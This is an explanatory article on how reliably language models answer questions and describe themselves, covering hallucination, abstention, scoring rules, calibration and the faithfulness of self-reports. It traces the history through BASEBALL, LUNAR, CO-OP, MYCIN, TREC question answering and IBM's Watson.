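# How reliably language models answer questions and report on themselves

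## What makes an answer or a self-report reliable

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose whether or not the answer is right. Often the model also makes a statement about itself, which researchers call a self-report, such as how sure it is, how it reached the answer, or what it would do in some other situation. A self-report can be wrong independently of the answer it accompanies. For example, a model may answer correctly but make up an account of how it got there, or it may give a wrong answer but rightly warn that the answer may be wrong.

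Programs have answered questions in ordinary English since 1961, but the early ones looked up facts in a database that people had compiled by hand. A language model has no such database, which causes many of the problems with its answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. During post-training, developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how random each pick is, so the same question can get different answers.

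That loop has no step for looking things up. What the model has kept of its training text is spread across its weights, and that text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Retrieval adds a lookup step. When a question comes in, separate software fetches documents from the web or a private collection and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The model can then deal with events after its cutoff, and the reader gets sources to check. An answer is grounded if its cited sources support it. A grounded answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong, and a true answer can carry an irrelevant citation.

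Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so the written steps affect the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials. The correct answer is 1, and models that reason in writing first do count the letters correctly. Whether a chain of thought also accurately describes what produced the answer is a separate question about self-reports.

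### Faults in the question and gaps in the system

"How far is it from Paris to Lyon?" is ambiguous because it has two reasonable readings, by road and by air, with different answers. An underspecified question leaves out information needed to settle on one answer. For example, the answer to "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" depends on the season. The two categories overlap, since one could say that the television question has a reading for every season, but the good reply tends to differ. A model can give both distances in one sentence, whereas with twenty possible seasons it does better to ask which one the user means.

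Other questions contain a false presupposition, meaning they assume something untrue. For example, "What time does the post office open on Sunday?" assumes that the post office opens on Sunday. If it doesn't, even "I don't know" is a poor reply, because the person asking needs to hear that the premise is wrong.

Some questions are sound, but the model lacks the answer. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it had the answer. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. False statements that a model presents as fact are called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A better reply would have been "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as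 refusing to answer and includes partial forms such as expressing uncertainty.

Wen and colleagues' survey separates faults in the question from gaps in the model's knowledge, with a further category for requests that a model should refuse on ethical grounds. A common way to make a system decline is to estimate its confidence and suppress answers that fall below a threshold. This can catch gaps in knowledge, but it does much less to catch faulty questions because, as Wen and colleagues point out, confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable. For example, a model asked how far away Lyon is may be justifiably confident of the distance by air when the person asking plans to drive.

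Most factual tests avoid this difficulty by cleaning up the questions beforehand. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei and colleagues required each question to have a single indisputable answer and kept it only if a second person independently arrived at the same one. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the questions, and from the disagreements Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was still faulty. Ambiguity was among the most common remaining faults. For example, some questions asked for the distance between cities without specifying driving or flying. For *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated procedure to rewrite or drop ambiguous questions.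 It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Scores on such tests therefore mainly reflect missing knowledge and give little indication of how a model handles the loosely phrased questions people ask.

### Scoring answers, errors and refusals

A model can answer a clear factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer. Some replies are harder to grade. In SimpleQA, a reply that names the right footballer but adds that another may also have scored counts as wrong, even though the second name is hedged. Jackson and colleagues add a grade for partly correct replies, such as 25 when the answer is 24.8.

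Accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. The net score is right answers minus wrong answers, here per 100 questions. A stricter score subtracts more for each wrong answer, and declining to answer earns zero under both scores.

Take an invented example with two systems and the same 100 questions. System A answers freely, while System B declines nearly half the time.

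| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Declined | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 20 of 30 = 67% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| Net score | 70 − 20 = 50 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Score at 3 points per error | 70 − 60 = 10 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

A has higher accuracy and a higher net score than B, but B scores clearly higher when each error loses three points. B overtakes A once the penalty exceeds 4/3 points, because A attempts 35 more questions than B and gets 20 more right and 15 more wrong. Those extra attempts succeed 57% of the time, which is good enough for a pub quiz but not for drug doses.

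Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses *p* points and declining scores zero. An answer with probability *c* of being right then earns *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) on average, so answering beats declining only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right; with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. With no penalty, any guess is worth making, so ranking models by accuracy encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9, so System A would score −110 and System B, which was right in 50 of its 55 attempts, would score 5. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would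 have scored above zero with that penalty.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these numbers to misread. A system with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no refusals has a hallucination rate of 100%, because neither of its failures was a refusal. A useless system that declines every question has a rate of 0%. The net score has a similar but milder weakness. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model declining all 6,000 questions would score 0, which in November 2025 would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

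Real rankings split in the same way as the invented one. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, a different model leads on each of the three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Which one is most reliable depends on how much an error should count against a model.

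### Scoring a stated probability

Instead of giving an unqualified answer or refusing, a system can attach a probability to its answer, but that probability also needs to be checked.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given at that confidence are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the common comparison with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage. Wei and colleagues also asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as its confidence.

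A reliable confidence score needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that it must separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. One common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. A system can also have discrimination without calibration. If it attaches 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones, its confidence in the wrong ones is far too high, but a user who learned the pattern could sort the answers without a mistake.

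The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. If a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, its calibration gap is 20 percentage points. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which makes 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50 in total and a Brier score of 0.25. That is a poor result, because a system that gave every answer 50% confidence would also score 0.25, however many were right.

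Had the system stated 70% for each of the ten, the score would have been 0.21. Overconfidence added the other 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point gap. The remaining 0.21 comes from giving all ten answers the same number, and only better discrimination (or more right answers) can reduce it. On average, a system gets its lowest Brier score by stating the true probability, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this property in training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, adding a Brier term to a reward that had counted only whether the answer was correct.

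### What a self-report has to get right

A confidence figure is a self-report about knowledge, and so is "I don't know". Reports on reasoning describe how the model reached an answer. Reports on internal states describe what is happening inside the program, and reports on behaviour describe what it would do in a given situation. The two tests for any of these reports are whether it is true and whether the thing it describes caused it.

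*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) discusses a report that almost certainly fails both. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Human writers describe their work this way, and the training text contains many such descriptions.

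A report can also be true without being caused by the fact it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as transformer-based (the transformer is the usual design for language models) because its training included that sentence. The model need not have inspected its own design. Lindsey calls the missing causal link "grounding", a different sense from grounding an answer in its sources. The link matters because without it a report need not change when the facts do. Conversely, a report can be false but informative, such as a confidence figure that always runs too high but still rises and falls with the model's actual grasp of the facts.

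For reports on knowledge, calibration tests whether the reports are true on average. It is harder to show that the model's knowledge causes them. A system that attaches 70% confidence to every answer is calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, even though its confidence doesn't depend on anything about the particular answer. Good discrimination between right and wrong answers is better evidence of causation, but not proof, because the report may rely on a signal that only correlates with its subject. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. For instance, confidence might drop whenever a question names an obscure person. That would separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well without depending on whether the model has the fact.

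An explanation of reasoning is faithful if it names what produced the answer. The explanation alone can't show whether it is faithful, so researchers introduce a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct option always came first in a prompt's sample questions, and models followed the pattern in their own answers. An explanation that mentions only the subject matter leaves out a known cause. Even one that mentions the pattern might do so because the pattern is visible in the prompt, so a careful experimenter also checks whether the explanation changes when the pattern stops influencing the answer.

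To test a model's reports about its internal states, the experimenter has to intervene in the model itself. Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a chosen concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's internal calculations and asked whether it detected anything unusual. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check whether the report was true, and he used runs without the insertion to check whether the insertion had made the difference. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also moves the inserted pattern to other positions in the text to see whether the reports follow it. To test a model's reports about its behaviour, Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on records of that behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be drawing on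 information that the records do not contain.

Introspection, in the strict sense, is a self-report that comes from the internal state it describes and not from general knowledge or visible text. Comșa and Shanahan use a looser definition, which allows a model to infer its state from its own output. In their example, Gemini 1.0 Pro was running at a low temperature and correctly judged that the setting was low from the consistency of its recent responses. Any reader of those responses could have drawn the same conclusion. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, the model denied having a temperature parameter, so the correct report alone does not show that the setting caused it.

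## Database interfaces and expert systems, 1961 to the 1990s

A programmer could trace any answer from an early question-answering program back to the table entries and hand-written rules that produced it, which is very hard to do with a language model's weights. The early programs also failed differently from language models. They rejected many questions that they had the data to answer, and when they misinterpreted a question, they could give an exact answer to something the user had not asked.

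### From an English question to a database query

*Baseball* (Green, Wolf and colleagues, 1961) described a program of the same name that answered questions about one year of American League games. For each game it stored the month, day, place, teams and scores. Users submitted questions on punched cards.

Take "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?" The program first looked up every word in its dictionary. "Who" had the meaning Team = ?, "Yankees" had the meaning Team = Yankees, and words such as "the" had no meaning at all. It then bracketed the phrases and identified "who" as the subject and "the Yankees" as the object. The entry for "beat" contained a small routine that marked the subject as the winning team and the object as the losing team. These steps produced a specification list:

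- Team (winning) = ?
- Team (losing) = Yankees
- Month = July
- Day = 4

A search routine went through the stored games, worked out who had won each one, and kept any that matched all four lines. The program then printed the results as an outline because it could not yet write sentences.

Some questions took more than one search. To answer "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program listed the teams that played on each day in July, counted them, searched that list for days with a count of eight, and counted those days.

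BASEBALL also printed the specification list, so a user could see how it had interpreted the question and check for mistakes. This simple self-report was trustworthy because the same list controlled the search.

Ten years later, LUNAR did the same job on a larger scale. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, explained how he and his colleagues built it to let geologists question NASA's chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Without it, a geologist had to know that the database listed aluminum as AL2O3 and high-alkali rocks as TYPEAS. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 entries. It parsed a question into a grammatical tree, and a set of rules turned the tree into a short program to run on the data. For example, a request for all the samples that contain silicon became:

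`(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))`

This query goes through the samples one at a time, keeps those in which the database records silicon, and prints their names. The hard part for LUNAR was translating the English question into the right query, since running the query was a mechanical lookup.

### LUNAR's trial with geologists

Woods' team demonstrated LUNAR at a lunar science conference in January 1971. According to *Solving the Problem of Meaning* (Johnson, 1985), it ran for an hour or two a day over about three days, and the geologists could phrase their questions as they would to a colleague. LUNAR answered 78% of their 111 requests correctly. Clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, caused 12% to fail, and the other 10% failed because the program could not parse or interpret them properly. Later accounts often give LUNAR a success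 rate of 90%, which counts the clerical failures as successes because the team fixed them quickly.

Even the 78% figure is generous, because the team had screened the questions, as Tennant (1980) pointed out in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*. They removed comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and anything that the database did not cover. A typist also entered the requests, so the trial did not test how the program coped with the geologists' own spelling, abbreviations and punctuation. The trial measured how much of the geologists' English LUNAR could handle when the data were known to be relevant, not how often a geologist with a real question would have got an answer.

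Johnson describes a psychology student who had to try five questions before LUNAR understood one. One of his attempts was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar did not include "all your", the database had no weights, and the program had no concept of owning a sample. Geologists did better partly because they could guess what a table of rock analyses would contain.

### Rejected questions and misread questions

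BASEBALL's grammar excluded dependent clauses, superlatives, questions about sequences such as winning streaks, and the words "and", "or" and "not". Green and colleagues argued that the program could still answer millions of questions and that users could break a complicated question into simpler ones. Breaking up questions this way works if users know what the grammar excludes.

*Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) reviewed three decades of database interfaces and listed a frequent complaint that users could not tell which questions a system could answer. One system, MASQUE, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question without the second "bordering". A user who succeeded with the longer wording would expect the shorter one to work, and a user who tried the shorter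 one first might give up on a question the system could answer.

Tennant collected similar cases. LADDER, a system for questions about Navy ships, accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu" but rejected it when the ship and the city swapped places. He also printed twelve plausible questions for PLANES, a database of aircraft flights and maintenance, and challenged readers to guess which ones it interpreted correctly. PLANES interpreted five correctly. It failed, for example, on "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May" because it took "perform" to refer to maintenance.

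A rejection also left users unsure what to change. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe people who blamed their phrasing and reworded questions about salaries, when the system had no salary data. Other users gave up on questions that would have worked with different wording. Some systems tried to help with messages that distinguished an unknown word from an unknown concept or overly complex syntax.

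Training users was another answer, but it gave up much of the advantage of using English. Before a formal test of LADDER, the evaluators gave each user a briefing packet and 90 minutes of instruction, including criticism of 39 practice requests. Tennant objected that this tested whether people could learn LADDER's version of English, when the point was to find out whether LADDER could handle theirs.

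A system that misread a question, unlike one that rejected it, might give the user no sign that something had gone wrong. Androutsopoulos and colleagues cite a system that matched questions against simple word patterns. When asked for "titles of employees in los angeles", it took "in" as the postal code for Indiana and reported the state in which each employee worked. The user could spot this mistake because states are not job titles, but a wrong number that looked plausible would have been much harder to catch.

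The ambiguity can also be in the logic of the question. "Has every student taken some course?" has two readings:

- Each student has taken at least one course: ∀*s* ∃*c* taken(*s*, *c*).
- There is a single course that all the students have taken: ∃*c* ∀*s* taken(*s*, *c*).

If Ann has taken only chemistry and Ben only physics, the answer is "yes" on the first reading and "no" on the second. A formal query has to express one reading or the other. One rule of thumb was to keep the quantifiers in the order of the English words, which gives the first reading, but the user would see only "yes" and not which reading the system had used.

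Designers found several ways to show users the choice between readings of an ambiguous question. A system called ASK repeated the question with its pronouns filled in, so "What is it?" became a question about the ship whose destination was unknown. Other systems could paraphrase both readings and let the user pick one, or answer both and label each answer. In 1961, Green and colleagues had already counted five meanings of "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" and expected that letting the computer question the user would be the most powerful improvement.

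These measures did not make the interfaces popular. In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that they would be a standard option for database software by 1987, but Androutsopoulos and colleagues found in 1995 that people still treated them as research projects or exotic products. Forms and graphical menus, which let users see which questions were possible, had taken over much of the work. Work on translating English into database queries has continued, and *NLI4DB* (2025) reviews the more recent systems.

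### How missing data become a "no"

A program can interpret a question correctly and still give a false answer if its database is incomplete. When BASEBALL found no matching game, it printed NO for a yes/no question and NO DATA for any other kind. If the database had been missing a Red Sox game played on July 7, the program would have answered "Did the Red Sox play on July 7?" with NO, just as it would if the team had had the day off.

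Reiter (1978) formally set out the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*. A system that makes this assumption treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it from the database. Most databases need a similar assumption because listing everything that is false would be impractical. An airline timetable, for example, lists only the flights that exist, so readers infer that an unlisted flight does not exist. That inference is sound as long as the timetable is complete.

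Scientific data are rarely complete in that way. To answer "Does every sample contain silicon?", LUNAR could go through the samples and check whether silicon "has been found in each one", as Woods put it. If a laboratory had not yet tested one of the samples for silicon, this method would give the answer "no". A list of samples without silicon would include the untested sample, and a count of samples with silicon might be too low. A reader could not tell from any of these answers whether a test was negative or missing. To avoid the problem, a database has to record which tests the laboratories ran and what they found, and the program has to be able to answer "unknown".

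DeepSeek-V3 invented dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A closed-world database with no entry for his birthday would not make up a date, but if asked about each month in turn, it would answer "no" twelve times, and one of those answers would be wrong.

Empty results also mislead users when a question contains a false presupposition. Kaplan (1982), in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System*, gave an example about a university course. A user asks which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system answers that there were none. The user asks whether anyone failed the course, and the system answers "no". The user then asks how many people passed, and the answer is zero. The user learns that the university did not offer CIS500 that term only after asking whether it did. Every answer is correct, but the first two suggest that the course was taught and everyone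 passed.

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, answered the first question with the correction that CIS500 was not given in spring 1977. It represented a question as a graph, with sets of things (students, courses, terms) as the points and the relations between them as the lines. Someone who asks a question normally assumes that each connected part of its graph describes something that exists. When the full query returned nothing, CO-OP ran smaller queries on the parts to find where the failure began. Here the part linking CIS500 to spring 1977 was already empty, so the reply did not need to mention students or grades.

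CO-OP found the false assumption in the structure of the question, so it needed no extra knowledge about universities. LUNAR had done something similar on a small scale, by reporting a problem when a question referred to "the" sample and there was not exactly one match. But CO-OP still depended on the closed-world assumption. If a clerk had failed to enter the spring course, CO-OP would have told the user that the course never took place, and such a specific correction is probably more convincing than the answer "none".

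### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Users had more reason to ask for an explanation from expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules that programmers had obtained from specialists, than from database interfaces, which mostly looked facts up. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. Under one of its several hundred rules, MYCIN concluded that an organism was probably *Bacteroides* if the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen.

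MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules whose conclusions could give the identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions. Those conditions became new goals, which could require further rules. When a fact had to come from the patient's records or the laboratory, the program prompted the doctor to enter it.

When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY. If the prompt was about whether the organism could grow without oxygen, MYCIN displayed its goal of identifying the organism, the conditions already established, and the rule that needed the missing one. Typing WHY again explained the higher-level goal that this goal served. HOW worked in the other direction, listing the rules and facts that had led to a conclusion.

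MYCIN generated these replies from the rules and the record of goals that had driven the consultation. The replies were therefore faithful by design and did not need the kind of test that researchers run on language models' explanations.

Each MYCIN rule also carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *Bacteroides* rule had a factor of 0.6. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A doctor could trace where the 0.8 came from, but the factors were judgments by the people who wrote the rules, and the method did not guarantee that they were well calibrated.

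### What the rule traces left out

Clancey (1983), who had worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the system's rules omitted much of the reasoning behind them. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. To explain this advice, MYCIN could give the rule and the child's age, but not the reason for the rule, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and discolors the teeth. The rule's author had used that knowledge but left it out of the rule. Without it, a doctor could not judge when to make an exception, for instance if the infection was life-threatening and no other drug would work.

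The trace obscured the purpose of some conditions. Clancey discussed a meningitis rule that required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition came first so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The program treated both conditions in the same way, so a reader of its explanation could mistake the age condition for a medical fact about the disease.

Swartout (1983) found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. A readable version of the code could show that the program lowered the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high, but not the reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis can both push the heart toward a dangerous rhythm. In *XPLAIN*, he gave a second program the medical causes and general principles of treatment, and had it write the advisory program and record each step. The finished system could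 then justify its advice from the medical causes as well as list its instructions. However, someone first had to write down all that background knowledge, and an error there would pass into both the advice and its justification.

Neither objection makes MYCIN's explanations unfaithful. They identified the rule that led the program to act, but doctors often wanted to know why they should believe the rule.

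### MYCIN against the specialists

Doctors also needed to know whether MYCIN's advice was good. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten past cases of meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same case summaries. With MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten recommendations per case.

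Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the recommendations without knowing that one set came from a computer. They marked each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. With ten cases and eight judges, every source of advice received 80 ratings.

| Source of the recommendation | Rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (average 55.5%) |
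| Junior specialist | 60% |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

The blinding matters because a judge who knew which advice came from a machine might have marked it more harshly, or been too impressed by it. Even the best human specialist failed to satisfy the judges more than a third of the time, so there was no agreed right answer, and perfect approval would have been an unreasonable standard for MYCIN. MYCIN's lead over that specialist was only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. This is good evidence that it was in the same range as specialists on meningitis, but poor evidence that it was better than the best of them. The study measured approval by experts, not what happened to patients.

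MYCIN's success on meningitis also did not carry over to neighboring problems. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) reported that MYCIN, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the diarrhea first. McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhea needed treatment too. MYCIN had no rules about this, so its HOW command could have accurately explained the recommendation without revealing the danger.

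## Answers extracted from documents, 1999 to 2019

Database interfaces and expert systems could use only the tables and rules that people had prepared for them, but most written information is ordinary text. From the late 1990s, researchers built systems that searched large collections of text and copied an answer from a document. These systems accepted questions on almost any subject. They typically erred by copying the wrong words, and many copied something even when no document contained the answer.

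### The TREC question-answering track

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, a series of shared tests for search software. In 1999 it added a track for question answering. Participants received a large collection of news articles and a list of short factual questions, such as "Who invented the paper clip?" A typical system answered in four steps:

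1. It classified the question. "Who" usually asks for a person.
2. It searched the collection for passages containing words such as "invented" and "paper clip".
3. It extracted candidates of the right type, in this case every person's name in those passages.
4. It ranked the candidates, for instance by how close each name stood to the words of the question, and returned the best.

A mistake at one step carries through to the final answer. If an article quotes a museum director on who invented the paper clip, the director's name may appear closest to the question's words and be ranked first.

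In the first years a system could return five responses per question, each a short piece of text and its source document. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 1999 track, the most accurate systems found a correct response for more than two thirds of the questions. Simple word matching was enough when a response could be 250 characters long, but a 50-character limit required more sophisticated processing.

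Long responses inflated the systems' scores, because a string of text could contain the answer by luck. Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* lists responses that assessors accepted in 2001 when the question was which river is known as the Big Muddy, including "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico". In 2002 NIST therefore allowed only one response per question and required it to contain the exact answer and no other text.

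The assessors also marked a correct answer "not supported" if the document did not support it, and the system got no credit. TREC was thus already testing for grounded answers, although the systems only had to copy a phrase, not write a paragraph.

The assessors often disagreed even about answers to short factual questions. In 2002, three of them judged every response, and they disagreed on half of the responses that at least one of them marked as something other than wrong. For "Who is Tom Cruise married to?", some accepted "Kidman" and others insisted on "Nicole Kidman". Most of these disputes made little difference to the ranking of systems, but a figure such as "58% correct" still depends a good deal on the assessors' judgment.

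### Questions with no answer in the collection

For 46 of the 500 questions in 2002, nobody found an answer in the roughly one million articles. The correct response to these was "NIL", meaning that the collection had no answer. A system that returned NIL for every question would have scored 9%.

The best system, from the Texas company Language Computer Corporation, answered 83% of all the questions correctly. It returned NIL 64 times and was right 37 times, so it identified 80% of the 46 unanswerable questions. The run with the second-highest score identified 39 of them, but only 22% of its NILs were correct, because it also returned NIL for well over a hundred questions that had answers in the collection.

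Voorhees found low NIL accuracy in all the leading runs except the top one. This was partly because many systems returned NIL when their search failed, whether or not there was any sign that the answer was missing. BASEBALL had the same weakness when it printed NO DATA, but it had searched all of its small table, whereas a text search can miss an answer because the article says "devised" where the question says "invented".

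### The confidence-weighted score

In 2002 NIST also asked each system to sort its 500 responses from most to least confident. Voorhees explains that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "don't know", so a system has to be able to recognize when it has found a correct one. The track's new score rewarded systems for putting their correct answers first. For *N* questions, it was

(1/*N*) × Σ (number right among the first *i*) / *i*, summed over ranks *i* = 1 to *N*.

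Suppose a system answers four questions and gets three right. Its score depends on where it ranks the error:

| Rank *i* | Error ranked third | Error ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.48 |

Accuracy is 75% in both columns. Had the system ranked its error last, where it belongs, the score would have been 0.94.

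The score affected the actual ranking of runs. One run with 54.2% of its answers right scored 0.691, while another with 58.0% right scored only 0.610 because it sorted its answers less well. This gap of 0.081 is unlikely to be due to the choice of assessors, since replacing one set of assessors with another never reversed the order of two runs that were 0.07 or more apart.

The score mixes accuracy with discrimination, and it ignores calibration because systems ranked their responses but gave no probabilities. It also weights the first few ranks very heavily. With 500 questions, the top response counts in all 500 running averages and the bottom response in only one, so a correct answer at the top adds about 3,400 times as much to the score as one at the bottom. A single disputed judgment near the top could noticeably change a system's score. Since every question had to have a response, the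 score could not show where a system should stop answering.

### How Watson turned evidence into a probability

The quiz show *Jeopardy!* makes players decide whether to answer. A player who buzzes in wins the clue's dollar value for a correct response and loses the same amount for an incorrect one. The break-even confidence is therefore 50%, although the scores and the other players can shift it. IBM built a system called Watson to play the game against human champions. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published shortly before the televised match, describes the system's design in detail.

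Watson's first steps resembled those of a TREC system. It analyzed the clue, looked for a word that indicated the type of answer, and searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles, books and other texts. It had no access to the web during play. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of the clues. The IBM team had counted 2,500 answer types in a sample of 20,000 clues, far too many to cover with hand-built tables.

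The search produced several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of questions, the correct answer was among the top 250. For the rest, analyzing those candidates further could not have produced the correct answer. A quick filter reduced the list to roughly 100. Watson then added each remaining candidate to the query and searched again for passages that might support it.

More than 50 scoring programs examined this evidence. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, one retrieved passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since both names appear beside the same words. Another program compared the grammar and scored Nixon higher, because the clue described the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who became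 a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

To combine the scores, IBM ran Watson on training questions with known answers and used machine learning to determine how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Watson then used the weighted scores to estimate the probability that each candidate was right. Before ranking the candidates, it merged different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so that one answer would not count as several. It buzzed if its confidence in the top candidate was high enough, and the confidence required depended on the state of the game.

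Watson could also display its evidence in groups. When asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, a simple search favored Bolivia because news reports often mention their border dispute. Watson chose Argentina, and its evidence profile showed stronger support for that answer from geography and from the passages. Because the profile summarized scores used in the ranking, it explained the answer faithfully, much as MYCIN's rule traces did, but in less detail. A user could see that geography had counted in Argentina's favor but could not easily tell why training had given geography that weight.

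### Precision and the share of questions attempted

Ferrucci and colleagues measured Watson by its precision, the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. Raising the confidence threshold makes a system attempt fewer questions, which should raise its precision. A plot of precision against the share of questions attempted shows both how accurate a system is and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

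A system that can answer 40 of 100 questions correctly will be right 40% of the time, however many it attempts, if its confidence is uninformative. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, its 50 most confident answers will include all 40 correct ones, for a precision of 80%. The table shows some points that IBM published, including results for PIQUANT, its earlier TREC system, after four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*.

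| | Questions attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all answers | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

In 2010, Watson would have answered about 60 of every 100 clues correctly and 10 incorrectly, and left 30 unanswered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the clues it did not answer correctly, would have been roughly 26% (10.5 out of 40.5).

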